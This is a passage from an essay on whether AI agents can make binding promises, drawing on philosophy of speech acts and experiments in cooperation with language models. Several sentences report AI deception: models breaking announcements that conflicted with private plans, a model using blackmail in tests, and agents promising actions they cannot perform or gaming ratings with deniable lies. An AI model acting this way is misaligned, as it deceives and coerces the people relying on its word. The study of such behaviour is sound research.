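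Losing access can affect an agent directly if the agent needs that access to reach its goals. A platform can make a ban last by checking business credentials, but in a market that lets anyone register under any name, an excluded agent can return by starting again under a new one.

Some lawyers think that an advanced AI could itself be a party to a contract. Linarelli (2019), in *Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Contract*, relies on the "objective theory" of contract in English and American law. Under this theory, courts look at what the parties said and did, not at what they privately thought. The American judge Learned Hand wrote that a party would normally remain bound by the usual meaning of its words even if twenty bishops proved that it had meant something else. Linarelli argues that if human contracts don't depend on private intentions, the lack of a humanlike mind doesn't prevent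 a machine from being a party to a contract.

That is a reasonable answer to the objection that a contract needs inner feeling. It doesn't supply a penalty, though, and a court order against an agent that owns nothing is worth nothing. Linarelli suggests that the law might require insurance or assets in escrow, meaning that a third party holds them. Companies provide a precedent, since they can't go to prison either. Linarelli also expects that a machine would need to recognise cheats and respond to trust and reputation before it could take part in human contracting. (Whether answerability is part of what makes words a promise at all is a separate question.)

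Some existing agents have no deposit and no traceable operator, and can freely take new names. Dennett's argument therefore applies to them, but not to every possible robot.

### Giving language models a reputation

A record can restrain an agent only if the agent takes it into account. Ren, Fu and colleagues tested this with a system called RepuNet in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025). They gave 20 GPT-4o-mini agents names, ages and personalities. Ten agents were self-interested and ten were altruistic, and they met in pairs over many rounds.

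After each meeting, an agent wrote a short description of its partner's reputation and scored it between −1 and 1. It did the same for its own reputation as it thought others saw it. It then decided whether to stay connected to the partner. It could also gossip about the partner to a third agent, which judged how credible the gossip was before updating its own opinion. The model did all of this by following written instructions, with no fixed formula for reputation.

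The agents faced three situations. One was a prisoner's dilemma, and another was a voluntary programme to save electricity, which helped the community but inconvenienced those who joined. In the third, which was closest to promising, one agent proposed how it would divide the proceeds of an investment, and another decided whether to hand over the money. If it did, the money doubled, and the first agent could stick to its proposal or take more.

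Ren and colleagues then removed parts of the system. The table shows average cooperation in the last five rounds:

| Condition | Prisoner's dilemma | Electricity programme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The full system similarly raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with two other models, from 10% to 95% with Qwen3 Plus and from 25% to 95% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents with good reputations formed tight clusters and cut off those with bad reputations. If all 20 GPT-4o-mini agents counted equally in the 93% cooperation rate, even the self-interested ones must have cooperated at least 86% of the time.

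These effects are large, but they mostly don't come from reputation across contexts. Removing gossip left each agent with only its own impressions of partners it had met, and cooperation barely fell. In a group of 20 that meets repeatedly, remembering and avoiding cheats may be enough to sustain cooperation. Gossip should matter more in a large market of strangers, which this experiment didn't include. The gossip was also about 90% positive, whereas an agent trying to avoid cheats needs to hear about bad partners.

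It's also hard to tell whether the agents were protecting their reputations or following a hint in their instructions, which told them to judge themselves and others on trustworthiness and on their inclination to help and cooperate. An agent may cooperate because this text suggests that it should, much as a sentence about the sustainable harvest changed how much GovSim agents caught. Ren and colleagues removed self-ratings and partner ratings together, so their results can't separate the two explanations. A useful test would keep the instructions but tell some agents that nobody else would ever see their record.

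Every agent also kept its name throughout, so none could cheat and return as a stranger, as Friedman and Resnick worried. The experiment shows that models can respond strongly to a reputation system when their identities are already fixed for them. In some other experiments, however, records lowered contributions.

### Lies that nobody can prove

An agent that cares about its record has reason to keep its promises, but also to break them in ways others can't detect. Tergiman and Villeval (2021), in *The Way People Lie in Markets*, found this pattern in people.

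In each of 27 rounds, a student acting as a project manager saw three cards, each with a 50% chance of showing a star. The manager reported the number of stars to an investor, who decided whether to invest. The computer then turned over one card at random, and the investment succeeded only if that card had a star. The manager earned much more if the investor invested, whatever the card showed.

A manager who announced three stars had lied if the card was blank, and the investor would know it. A manager who announced two stars was safe, because either card was possible. Some managers got a new investor each round, while others kept the same one. The table covers managers who lied at least once, and shows how often they told each lie when they had the chance:

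| Lie | Chance that the card exposes it | New investor each round | Same investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three stars announced, none present | Certain | 27.9% | 1.4% |
| Three announced, one present | Two in three | 30.7% | 2.5% |
| Three announced, two present | One in three | 41.5% | 16.7% |
| A false announcement of one or two stars | None | 52.1% | 46.7% |

Keeping the same investor nearly eliminated the riskiest lies but had no clear effect on the deniable ones. It also made a careful strategy much more common. Managers who followed it announced three stars only when that was true, and otherwise told only lies that the card couldn't expose. Of the managers who lied, 47.4% followed this strategy with a fixed investor, compared with 8.6% when investors changed.

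This is because investors in fixed pairs invested only 16% of the time after catching a lie, but 63% of the time after a blank card that exposed no lie. They punished proven dishonesty rather than bad results. Managers who used the careful strategy also earned more than other liars in fixed pairs.

Tergiman and Villeval tested reputation within a single relationship. It reduced false announcements overall, from 50.4% to 30.5%, but the lies shifted towards deniable ones. There is no obvious reason why reputation across contexts would avoid this shift, since strangers usually know even less about what happened. The students in Grubiak's experiment also broke more promises when they could blame the computer.

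On the lake, a promise to take "ten tons" is easy to check if the catches are public, but it is almost impossible to prove that someone broke a promise to "fish responsibly." If the fishers see only the remaining stock, which also varies with the weather, a cheat can blame a bad spawning season. Vague promises and private catches both reduce *p* in the condition for keeping a promise. An agent trained to protect its record might learn to make vaguer promises instead of taking fewer fish.

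### Names for agents that can be copied

Engineers have begun to build records that would carry an agent's reputation from one place to another. The best-studied example is ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on public blockchains, which launched on Ethereum in January 2026. It gives each agent an identity and lets clients leave feedback that anyone can read.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected the records from three blockchains up to mid-May. They found more than 170,000 registered agents, but only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file and at least one working service. Many of the reviewers appeared to be Sybils, false identities that one operator uses to pose as many people.

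| Blockchain | Reviewers that appeared to be Sybils | Rated agents with no valid feedback from anyone else | Median cost of leaving feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 15.8% | $0.055 |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 77.9% | $0.0042 |
| Base | 90.6% | 86.8% | $0.0027 |

ERC-8004 bars an agent's owner from reviewing it, but an owner can open another account for a few cents and review the agent from there. Feedback rarely came with proof that the reviewer had dealt with the agent. Agent identities can also be transferred, so someone could buy an agent with a good record and cheat under its name. Xiong and colleagues concluded that the feedback could not serve as a sign of trustworthiness in its current form. They gave the standard's developers suggestions for changing it, and newer versions may do better.

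Even an accurate reputation score can tempt an agent to steal. In the model in *Tempting the Agent*, an agent with an excellent record handles more money and so can steal more at once. It stays honest only if the value of its future business, plus the cost of recovering from the theft, exceeds what it could take today. *AgentValve* (2026) notes that a reputation score alone does not limit what a buyer might lose, and proposes capping payments according to how much trust honest agents have extended to the seller's part of the network. Fake agents cannot raise that cap by endorsing each other.

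The once-in-a-lifetime identifier would help here, but only if it is clear what counts as one player. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that methods for proving that someone is a unique person don't carry over to agents, which operators can copy at almost no cost. It suggests identifying agents by fingerprints of their models, statements from their operators or money they have staked. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) combines fingerprints of an agent's algorithm and behaviour with a cryptographic identity and a record of who is liable for it. An operator can keep an agent's name while replacing the model behind it, so that the old record no longer describes the agent. The fingerprints address this problem, which doesn't arise with people.

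*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tying agents to people by giving each person at most one root credential and letting other agents see which agents share an owner. A hundred endorsements from one owner's agents would then carry little weight. This is close to Friedman and Resnick's proposal, except that the lasting identity belongs to the owner.

It would also make the condition for keeping promises much easier to meet. Suppose an operator runs 100 other agents, and each would lose a tenth of a ton if news of one agent's overfishing got out. With a 50% chance of discovery, the operator's expected loss is 5 tons, more than the 4-ton gain, and the operator, unlike the agent, can't escape that loss by making a fresh copy.

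### What training can supply

Training can make an agent protect its reputation. A reinforcement learner could learn to do this if its training covers many relationships, its reward counts the losses in all of them, and its partners respond to what it did elsewhere. If each lake is a separate exercise and no record carries over, the learner gains nothing by protecting its reputation. Language models may need less training, since written instructions were enough to change how Ren and colleagues' agents behaved. But a model told to maximise today's catch may ignore losses on other lakes.

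An agent rewarded for high ratings has reason to seek them by any available means, including deniable lies and false reviews. It would be safer for developers to reward the agent for making specific promises and keeping them, with checks that the agent can't predict.

Training can't give an agent a name that others recognise, or make strangers keep honest records of what it did. Recognised names, honest records and deposits all need registries, platforms, courts or some other institution. These institutions can restrain even an agent that doesn't care about its record, as long as its operator cares. Training without institutions is less dependable. If an agent cares only about how others see it and can get a new name for a few cents, it has a reason to keep its promise only until breaking it is worth more than the name.

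## Whether a machine's words can be a promise

A lasting name or a deposit can give a fisher a reason to take only 10 tons, but neither turns "I will take 10 tons" into a promise. The fisher could just be forecasting what it will do, based on its own habits. If it then takes 20 tons, it was mistaken about itself, whereas if it had promised to take 10, it would have wronged the other four.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), a promise is owed only to the people who received it, and the speaker seems to create the obligation merely by speaking. David Hume found this so mysterious that he compared it to transubstantiation. The people who received the promise can also release the speaker from it, which they can't do with a forecast. If the other four tell the fisher to take 20 tons, it no longer has to stop at the 10 it promised.

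### Four accounts of what binds a speaker

Philosophers disagree about where the obligation comes from, and their answers affect whether a machine could have one.

Some philosophers treat promising as a normative power, an ability to bind oneself just by communicating that one is doing so. Joseph Raz held that people have this power because it is good for them to be able to commit themselves to others and cooperate. He allowed that institutions can hold such powers too, so the holder need not be human. David Owens based the power on the listener's interest in having a say over what the speaker does, and people could easily have that interest when the speaker is a machine. But both accounts apply only to speakers that can have obligations, and we can't conclude that an artificial fisher can bind itself just because that would be useful.

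Others explain promises by a social convention. John Rawls compares promising to hitting a home run, which nobody can do without the rules of baseball. The main rule of promising is that anyone who says "I promise to do X" in the right circumstances must do X, unless they have an excuse. For Rawls, someone who breaks a promise free-rides on a fair practice whose benefits they have accepted. An artificial fisher can say the words, and it benefits when the others limit their catch in return. It is less clear whether the fisher accepts those benefits voluntarily. Still, people can extend their conventions to new participants, so this account is probably the easiest for a machine to satisfy.

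In T. M. Scanlon's account, speakers must keep a promise because they deliberately led someone to count on it. For this duty to arise, the speaker must know that the listener wants assurance and aim to provide it, and each must know that the other understands this. A language model can raise expectations, but to meet these conditions it would need to grasp what others know and want. The account also has trouble with notorious promise-breakers. If nobody believes a fisher any more, its next promise raises no expectations, and it is unclear why that promise should be binding.

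Margaret Gilbert holds that a promise is a joint commitment by speaker and listener to a plan in which the speaker does what it said. Each must openly express readiness to commit, and both must know that this has happened. Five fishers who write "ten tons each" and "agreed" in a shared chat appear to do that. Whether they have made a joint commitment depends on whether the words must express an actual state of readiness.

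### Conditions for a speech act

Promising is a speech act, something a person does by saying something. Asserting, warning and betting are also speech acts. The philosopher J. L. Austin developed the idea in the mid-twentieth century. Promises and threats are commissives, speech acts that commit the speaker to a future action. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) reports one view that commissives are inappropriate from language systems because these systems have neither bodies nor human psychology.

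A promise takes more than the right words. Green and Michel (2022) point out in *What Might Machines Mean?* that someone who says "I promise to visit you" while asleep has promised nothing. Many philosophers, following Paul Grice, require the speaker to intend to affect the listener's mind, partly through the listener's recognition of that intention. A promise also presupposes that the speaker can keep it.

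Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) make the more radical claim, in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, that even literal meaning requires intentions of a kind that language models cannot plausibly have. Leighton replies in *Do LLMs Speak?* that maps and diagrams have no intentions either, yet people draw conclusions from them and check them for errors. The fishers in GovSim could use one another's "ten tons" in the same way. It is harder to say whether anyone has promised anything by producing those words.

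### Tiehen's argument from other minds

Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argues that no standard language model can meet Grice's condition. The argument doesn't depend on whether models are conscious or have intentions of other kinds:

1. A system can't learn what causes what from statistical patterns alone.
2. Standard language models learn only from such patterns, so they don't understand causation.
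3. To understand minds is to have a causal theory of how beliefs, desires and other mental states produce behaviour.
4. So language models don't understand minds.
5. To perform a speech act, a speaker must aim to affect a listener's mind through the listener's recognition of that aim.
6. So language models can't perform speech acts, including promises.

The first two steps come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Tiehen illustrates them with church records from Murcia, Spain, where rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. Prayer might have brought the rain, but more likely, droughts led people to pray and also tended to end in rain. The correlation fits both explanations, so a system with only the correlation could not tell whether praying would help.

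The second step seems out of date for many current models, because developers also train them by reinforcement learning, which is closer to running experiments than to studying records of past events. Such training doesn't prove that a model acquires a causal theory of minds, but Pearl's objection to passive learning no longer rules it out.

Step 5 depends on which theory of speech acts is right. Tiehen accepts that the argument may fail if speech acts work by expressing the speaker's state or by following a convention. Under Rawls's rule, for example, a speaker might promise by saying the right words in the right setting, much as an official can marry two people regardless of what he or she has in mind.

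Language models also do well on tests of reasoning about minds. In one study that Tiehen cites, GPT-4 answered 93% of the most deeply nested questions correctly (such as what one person believes another wants a third to think), compared with 82% for people. Tiehen replies that the models could have learned how words such as "believe" and "want" occur together in text, without having any theory of the states those words describe. On this view, models that regularly lied or made threats in pursuit of their goals would be better evidence of such a theory.

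Some evidence of that kind now exists. Most of the announcements that Claude Opus 4.6 broke in the July experiment already conflicted with its private plans when it made them, and an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes used blackmail in tests. Both set-ups were artificial, but by Tiehen's standard these results weaken the case that language models have no working grasp of other minds.

### The argument from sanctions

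Even a machine that understood its listeners perfectly might be unable to assert anything. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that asserting is a social practice governed by norms. To take part, a speaker must produce outputs whose function is to describe things, and the others it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model that has only learned to continue text fails the first requirement. A model that developers have fine-tuned to be correct may meet it, but Butlin and Viebahn think it still fails the second.

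Their argument concerns assertion, but it applies at least as well to promises, since a broken promise gives a particular person grounds for complaint. The first requirement also has a counterpart for promises. An announcement would have the right function if its job were to make the speaker later act as announced, and training might give it that job.

The strength of the second requirement depends on what counts as a sanction. If a sanction is any loss that the agent's behaviour responds to, a reinforcement learner that loses reward when the others shut it out of the lake can meet the requirement. Whether people can penalise a machine, which Dennett doubted, then depends on how they build it and on the institutions around it. If a sanction must also include blame that the agent understands as blame, far fewer machines would qualify, perhaps none.

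Leighton makes a related distinction between responding to norms and owning them. A language model can correct itself when someone challenges it, and Leighton counts this as real participation in language. But the model doesn't treat its statements as commitments that others can hold it accountable for. If that is right, a fisher agent could apologise for taking 20 tons and cut its next catch without having been answerable for the first catch.

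### Speaking on someone else's behalf

Green and Michel avoid much of this difficulty by letting the machine speak for someone who can clearly make commitments. A spokesperson can announce that a city council approves a new bus station without personally approving anything. Green and Michel call the council the principal and the spokesperson its proxy. They argue that a machine can perform speech acts as a proxy if its words stay within what its principal is committed to and it has objectives of its own.

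An objective, in their sense, doesn't require consciousness. The machine must represent how the world should change, and act on this. It must also have enough concepts, and be able to infer enough from them, for the representation to be more than a label. For example, if the marble is in the bowl, the machine should conclude that the marble is not in the cup. Their example of such a machine is an imaginary police robot that patrols a German motorway, questions speeding drivers and chooses between a warning and a fine. Because the robot speaks for the police, it doesn't need the nested intention that Grice described.

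A company fishing the lake could authorise its agent to agree to catches on its behalf. When the agent says "ten tons", the company has promised, and the agent needs no guilt, reputation or moral standing for the promise to bind. The four supports of human promises then have to be present in the company, or in the law that applies to it. Green and Michel claim only that these conditions are sufficient, and they doubt that the method covers every speech act. They say a machine's apology would be insincere unless the machine could feel regret.

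But the proxy account doesn't make the agent itself a promiser. A promise gives a particular listener a claim against whoever made it, and Löhr (2025) argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that a chatbot's proxy status can't account for that claim. Responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot, so we must either accept that chatbots don't really speak or widen our notion of responsibility to include them.

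The gap looks small when a company has authorised the agent's exact words, because the other fishers know whom to complain to. It is larger when the agent improvises, and largest when nobody can find the operator. Company law offers a precedent for widening the notion of responsibility, but companies have property and staff who can answer for them. If people could blame an agent but never get anything from it, the wider notion would hardly help the other fishers.

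There may also be a position between the two options. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, find serious arguments both for and against chatbot assertion. Tiehen mentions their category of "proto-assertion", which resembles assertion but demands less. Green and Michel dislike such intermediate categories because they think a speaker has either promised or not. An intermediate category could still be informative in practice if it specified which parts of a promise were present.

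### A signal that two learners invented

Suppose two reinforcement learners share a lake, and each can send signal A or B before it fishes. The signals mean nothing at first. After long training, one learner takes its sustainable share in 95% of the months when it sends A and overfishes in most other months. Its partner has learned to limit its own catch after receiving an A.

Green and Michel would probably call this signalling. A tree frog's bright skin signals that the frog is poisonous because natural selection shaped the skin to convey that. Training could shape a learner's signal in a similar way. A harmless frog with bright skin sends a false signal, but it hasn't broken a promise.

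The signal might not affect the catch. Perhaps a low stock leads the learner both to send A and to fish less, just as drought led to both prayer and rain in Murcia. A researcher could check by forcing the learner to send A at random. If it then fished less, sending the signal would be reducing its catch, which is part of what promising does in people.

The signal would come closer to creating an obligation if the partner punished overfishing more heavily after an A than after a B. The pair would then have a practice in which the signal changed what counted as a breach. That would be the beginning of a convention, although Rawls also required the practice to be fair and its benefits voluntarily accepted. A simple Q-learner still could not meet Scanlon's conditions, because it has no estimate of what anyone expects. The guilt-averse learners of Nguyen and colleagues did have such an estimate,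 so they would come somewhat closer.

### A promise that the speaker cannot remember

A language model writes "I promise to take 10 tons next month", but the next month it starts a new conversation with no record of having written that.

*Empty Commitments* measured how often models make promises they have no means of keeping, such as "I will remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot that runs only when the user writes. Four small open models, given 293 requests for later action but no tools or information about their set-up, failed in 45.9% of their responses. Most of these failures could mislead a user into thinking something had been arranged. A more powerful model, GPT-6.1 Sol, kept its failure rate to 4.4%, mainly by declining or asking questions. But even with a tool that made the later action possible, every model sometimes promised the action without using the tool.

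The forgetful fisher is a slightly different case. It can still take 10 tons next month out of habit, but not because it promised to.

Someone who forgets a promise still owes it, and the other person can remind them. The other fishers could likewise remind the model by showing it last month's chat. On the convention and joint-commitment accounts, a public record could be enough to show what the agent owes, if the new conversation counts as the same agent. If the weights have changed or nobody has kept the chat, the operator may be the only one left to remind.

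### The airline that had to pay

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for them within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for a refund. Air Canada refused because its actual policy excluded claims after travel.

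In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected the idea, calling the chatbot "just a part of Air Canada's website".

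The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and did not rule on a promise, although people sometimes describe the case as one in which a company had to keep its chatbot's promise. The airline owed Moffatt reasonable care but carelessly gave out false information, and Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on it. An outdated web page could have led to the same result. The damages were the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the bereavement fares, so Moffatt ended up with roughly what the chatbot had said was available.

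The ruling fits the expectation account best, particularly Judith Jarvis Thomson's version, in which a promise invites someone to rely on the speaker. It doesn't fit Green and Michel's proxy account very well. The chatbot wasn't carrying out Air Canada's existing commitments, because its words fell outside what the airline had decided to offer, yet the airline still had to pay. Moffatt could get compensation without anyone solving Löhr's puzzle about who had spoken.

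### What a forecast leaves out

A good forecast is enough for deciding how much to fish next month. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that present language models can't give their word, because they lack the kind of respect for a partner that this requires. They may instead be like reliable clocks, from which people can learn the time without taking anyone's word for it. A fisher could use another agent's announcements in the same way, after learning how that model's words relate to its catches. Only the catch affects the lake, so whether the announcements count as promises makes no difference to next month's stock if behaviour stays the same.

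The difference between a forecast and a promise becomes important when the temptation to take more grows. If the price of fish doubles, an agent that forecast a catch of 10 tons can honestly change its forecast to 20, but a promise is supposed to assure the others that the agent will stay at 10.

A false forecast also gives nobody a claim to compensation. When one fisher took 20 tons in the first lake example, the group restored the stock by catching only 6 tons each the next month, so most of the reduction fell on the four who had held back. A fisher who had broken a promise could instead catch nothing that month and give the others its extra 10 tons. The other four would each catch 7.5 of the month's 30 tons and receive another 2.5, so they would lose nothing.

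| Catch over both months, after any transfer | Fisher who took 20 tons | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| The group shares the loss | 26 tons | 16 tons |
| The fisher makes full repair | 10 tons | 20 tons |

Without a promise, the four might still demand this on grounds of fairness, or because the lake has a rule against overfishing. But a mistaken forecast would not by itself give them a claim against the fisher.

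A promise also differs from a forecast in that the speaker can be released from it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models handle release properly. In a workplace chat, an assistant promised one person that it would do something later, such as book a room once the agenda was final. Someone then cancelled the request. Only the person who had received the promise, or someone with that person's or the operator's authority, had the right to cancel it.

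Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, went ahead with its promise in 69% of runs after someone with the right to do so had directly cancelled it, often after acknowledging the cancellation. Two larger models, Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-6.1-sol, never did this, but they dropped the promise in 89% and 83% of runs when an ordinary colleague without that right told them to. With a paragraph of instructions about who could cancel, both usually checked with the right person first.

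Some models also needed help tracking whether a promise still stood. When the agents kept a written ledger of their promises, four of the five models tested stopped carrying out cancelled ones. For gpt-6-luna, adding the ledger to the instructions raised the share of fully correct responses from 49% to 83%. Designers can therefore build much of what is needed to release an agent from a promise without deciding whether the agent has a real obligation.

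Artificial agents would need to take particular care with promises when five fishers share a lake, because a fisher who promises to catch at most 10 tons owes that promise to the other four. If one of them says "go ahead, take 20", the promise to the other three still stands. An agent that drops its promise whenever anyone tells it to would let one fisher give away fish that the other three were counting on.

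## Promises between people and machines

When a person and a machine exchange promises, at most one of them has the four human supports. Guilt might lead the person to keep a promise, if people can feel guilty about letting down a machine. The machine might be reliable for other reasons, and the person then needs only grounds for believing that it is reliable. Such agreements could therefore work with the human supports on one side, or perhaps on neither.

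### One conversation with a predictable partner

Anwar and Georgalos tested such agreements with 234 participants in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where defecting earns a player more in any single round but both players do better if both cooperate. Most participants played against GPT-5.2 and knew it. Each played seven games, with a fresh copy of the model for each game. Some never talked to the AI, some chatted with it before each game, and some before every round. A fourth group played other people and chatted before every round.

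| Partner and chance to talk | Rounds in which the participant cooperated | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 49% | 45% |
| AI, chat before each game | 84% | 81% |
| AI, chat before every round | 85% | 83% |
| Person, chat before every round | 76% | 69% |

A single chat produced nearly all the effect. In an earlier experiment between people, chatting before every round added another 11 percentage points. Anwar and Georgalos think people use the later chats to repair broken agreements, and that there was little to repair with the AI. In every condition, the AI began by cooperating in about 90% of games or more. When cooperation broke down, the person had usually defected first.

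The AI opened in much the same way with or without chat, so the improvement must have come from the people. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that talking coordinated the two sides' expectations. Once participants knew that the AI would cooperate for as long as they did, cooperating was also in their own interest. Against a partner that copies the other player's last move, a single defection gains 7 points but loses 30 in the next round, if there is one, for an expected loss of 24.

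Participants who couldn't chat seem to have learned some of this from experience. In their first three games, both sides cooperated in 34% of rounds, compared with 52% in the last three. These participants would have learned faster from the AI's messages. Before a game, the AI discussed the payoffs in 78% of its contributions and threatened to punish defection in 96%. Talk may have worked here partly by explaining the game, as it seems to have done in GovSim.

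The researchers did not ask participants what they expected, so this explanation is still an inference. The two groups also played in different cities, the silent group in Birmingham and the people who chatted with the AI in Lancaster. A difference between two groups of students is unlikely to explain all of a gap of 35 percentage points, but it could explain some of it.

Participants also seemed to follow different strategies with the AI. Among those who chatted before every round with another person, an estimated 40% copied their partner's last move, and 15% cooperated whatever the partner did. With the AI, almost nobody copied and 40% cooperated unconditionally. If these estimates are right, a machine that started to defect could easily exploit the unconditional cooperators.

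But the estimates are shaky because only 16% of the rounds in that AI group came after a defection. In all the other rounds, someone who would retaliate against a defection makes the same move as someone who never would.

### Who kept the promises

According to the paper's summary, participants kept their promises to cooperate but carried out their threats only about half the time. Speakers kept 94% to 98% of their conditional promises, in which they said they would cooperate if the other side did. These figures combine statements by people and the AI, and the AI made most of them. People made at most 33 of the 864 conditional promises and at most about 14 of the 108 threats.

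These results are therefore mainly about GPT-5.2, which appears very reliable in them. But the same model broke 74% of its announcements in Shi and colleagues' fishing game, which had a different structure, AI partners and an instruction to maximise the agent's own outcome.

The threats may not have been bluffs either. The count covers threats made just after the partner defected, and treats a threat as carried out only if the speaker defected on its next move. A speaker that offered one more chance and warned of punishment next time would count as not following through, even though it did what it said.

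The published figures imply that people cooperated after at least 83% of the commitments they made to the AI. In the chats before each game, people made about 190 commitments and the AI made about 475. The speaker then failed to cooperate after about 32 of these. The 83% minimum assumes that people made all 32 of those commitments.

People kept their promises to the AI at a high rate, but most people who chatted with it cooperated whether or not they had made a promise. In the games between people, participants cooperated 85% of the time after making a commitment and 78% of the time after other messages, a difference that could be due to chance. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that people feel bound by promises they make to a machine. Their data fit this explanation, but they fit a simpler one equally well, that people cooperated because they benefited from it.

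### The machine penalty

People tend to treat machines worse than they treat each other when cooperating isn't in their own interest. Researchers call this the machine penalty. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) studied it in *Algorithm exploitation*, using games that participants played once, without talking. In one game, the first player could settle for 30 points each or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player could share, giving each player 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player nothing. Among second players, 75% shared when a person had trusted them, compared with 34% when an AI had.

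Suspicion was not the cause, since about four in five second players had expected their partner, whether a person or an AI, to trust them. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, 49% of players cooperated with a person and 36% with an AI. Karpus and colleagues found no significant difference in a Stag Hunt, where defecting against a cooperative partner gains nothing. People seem to have exploited the machines because they gained from it, not because they wanted to beat them.

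In another game, the partner took a risk purely for the participant's benefit. Of the participants who could then return the favour, 43% did so for a person and 22% for an AI. Those who exploited the AI reported feeling less guilty than those who exploited a person. In terms of the guilt formula, the weight *θ* seems to be lower when the other party is a machine, even if the machine appears to expect just as much. (People described their guilt after they had chosen, so the reports can't show that a lack of guilt led them to defect.)

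*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* reports that people in some cultures are more likely to exploit cooperative machines than people in others, so the results of Karpus and colleagues may not hold in every country.

Suspicion may matter in other settings. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes a study in which people cooperated less when they knew that ChatGPT was making their partner's decisions, and expected it to be selfish. A machine can reassure a suspicious partner by saying what it will do and then doing it. But if a person already expects the machine to cooperate and doesn't mind taking advantage of it, a more convincing promise won't help.

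### Talking without a future

Unlike participants in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, those in the experiments of Karpus and colleagues couldn't talk and never met the same partner again. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, allowed talk but still gave participants a new partner every round. In their experiment, 1,152 Chinese students exchanged messages twice before each of ten prisoner's dilemmas. Some played other students, and others played GPT-4 agents with one of three personas. The main results come from participants who knew whether their partner was a machine.

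The "cooperative" agents aimed for the best joint result and always kept their promises. The "selfish" agents pursued their own interests and often broke their promises. The "fair" agents weighed both sides' interests but slightly favored their own, and sometimes broke promises. People cooperated with the fair agents about as much as with other people, and significantly less with the cooperative or selfish ones.

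A perfect record of promise-keeping therefore didn't protect the cooperative agents. GPT-5.2 was almost as cooperative in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, and people rewarded it. The obvious difference is that GPT-5.2 would meet the same person again and could retaliate, while the agents in Wang and colleagues' experiment could not.

| Experiment | Could they talk? | Same partner next round? | Cooperation with known machines |
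|---|---|---|---|
| Karpus and colleagues, prisoner's dilemma | No | No | Lower than with people |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | No | Lower, except with fair agents |
| Anwar and Georgalos | Yes | Yes | At least as high as with people |

These experiments also used different models, countries and payoffs, so the comparison can't prove that a shared future removes the penalty. People can also cooperate with machines as often as with humans without a shared future, as they did with the fair agents. Wang and colleagues suggest that people recognised that these agents were willing to cooperate, but only with those who also cooperated. Participants who played fair agents also expected other participants to cooperate more, which fits Bicchieri's view that talk works by changing what people think others will do.

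Even with fair agents, people broke their promises more often than they did with other people. Overall cooperation was still similar because people reached agreements with the fair agents more often.

Wang and colleagues also found that people cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke their promises. The paper acknowledges that this is a correlation, so it would be a mistake to design agents to break promises on purpose. The personas differed in much more than their honesty, and an agent may have broken its promise because the person's messages made cooperation look risky.

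### Machines that say what they are about to do

A machine can keep its promises better than the people it deals with. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) describes a learning program called S# ("S sharp"), which predates modern chatbots. It chooses among ready-made strategies, such as offering a fair deal and punishing anyone who departs from it. Each strategy comes with stock phrases that describe it, so the program's messages match the strategy it has chosen.

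In the final study, 66 volunteers played three repeated games with each other and with S#. Letting both players send messages from a fixed list doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, whether people were playing S# or each other. Pairs of S# programs cooperated most of all. S# usually carried out the plans it proposed and kept cooperating once cooperation was established, while many people did neither. Crandall and colleagues estimated that human pairs would have done nearly as well as S# pairs if people had done both.

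S# did this without guilt, group identity or a reputation outside the game. But the screen hid who was playing, and many participants couldn't tell the program from a person. The study shows that a program's words can coordinate people as well as human words can, but it leaves open whether people would treat the program equally well if they knew what it was.

In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2022), partners proposed cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma and kept their commitments over several trials. About 60% to 80% of participants proposed, promised and chose cooperation in return, whether the partner was a person or an AI. As in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, people repeatedly saw the machine do what it said it would.

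People may find it easier to take a risk on a machine than on another person, because betrayal by a person feels worse. In *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?*, Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo compared trust in people with trust in a machine that made each choice with the same probability as people did. Participants trusted the machine more. This doesn't contradict the machine penalty, which appears when people decide how to treat a machine that has already trusted them or that they expect to cooperate.

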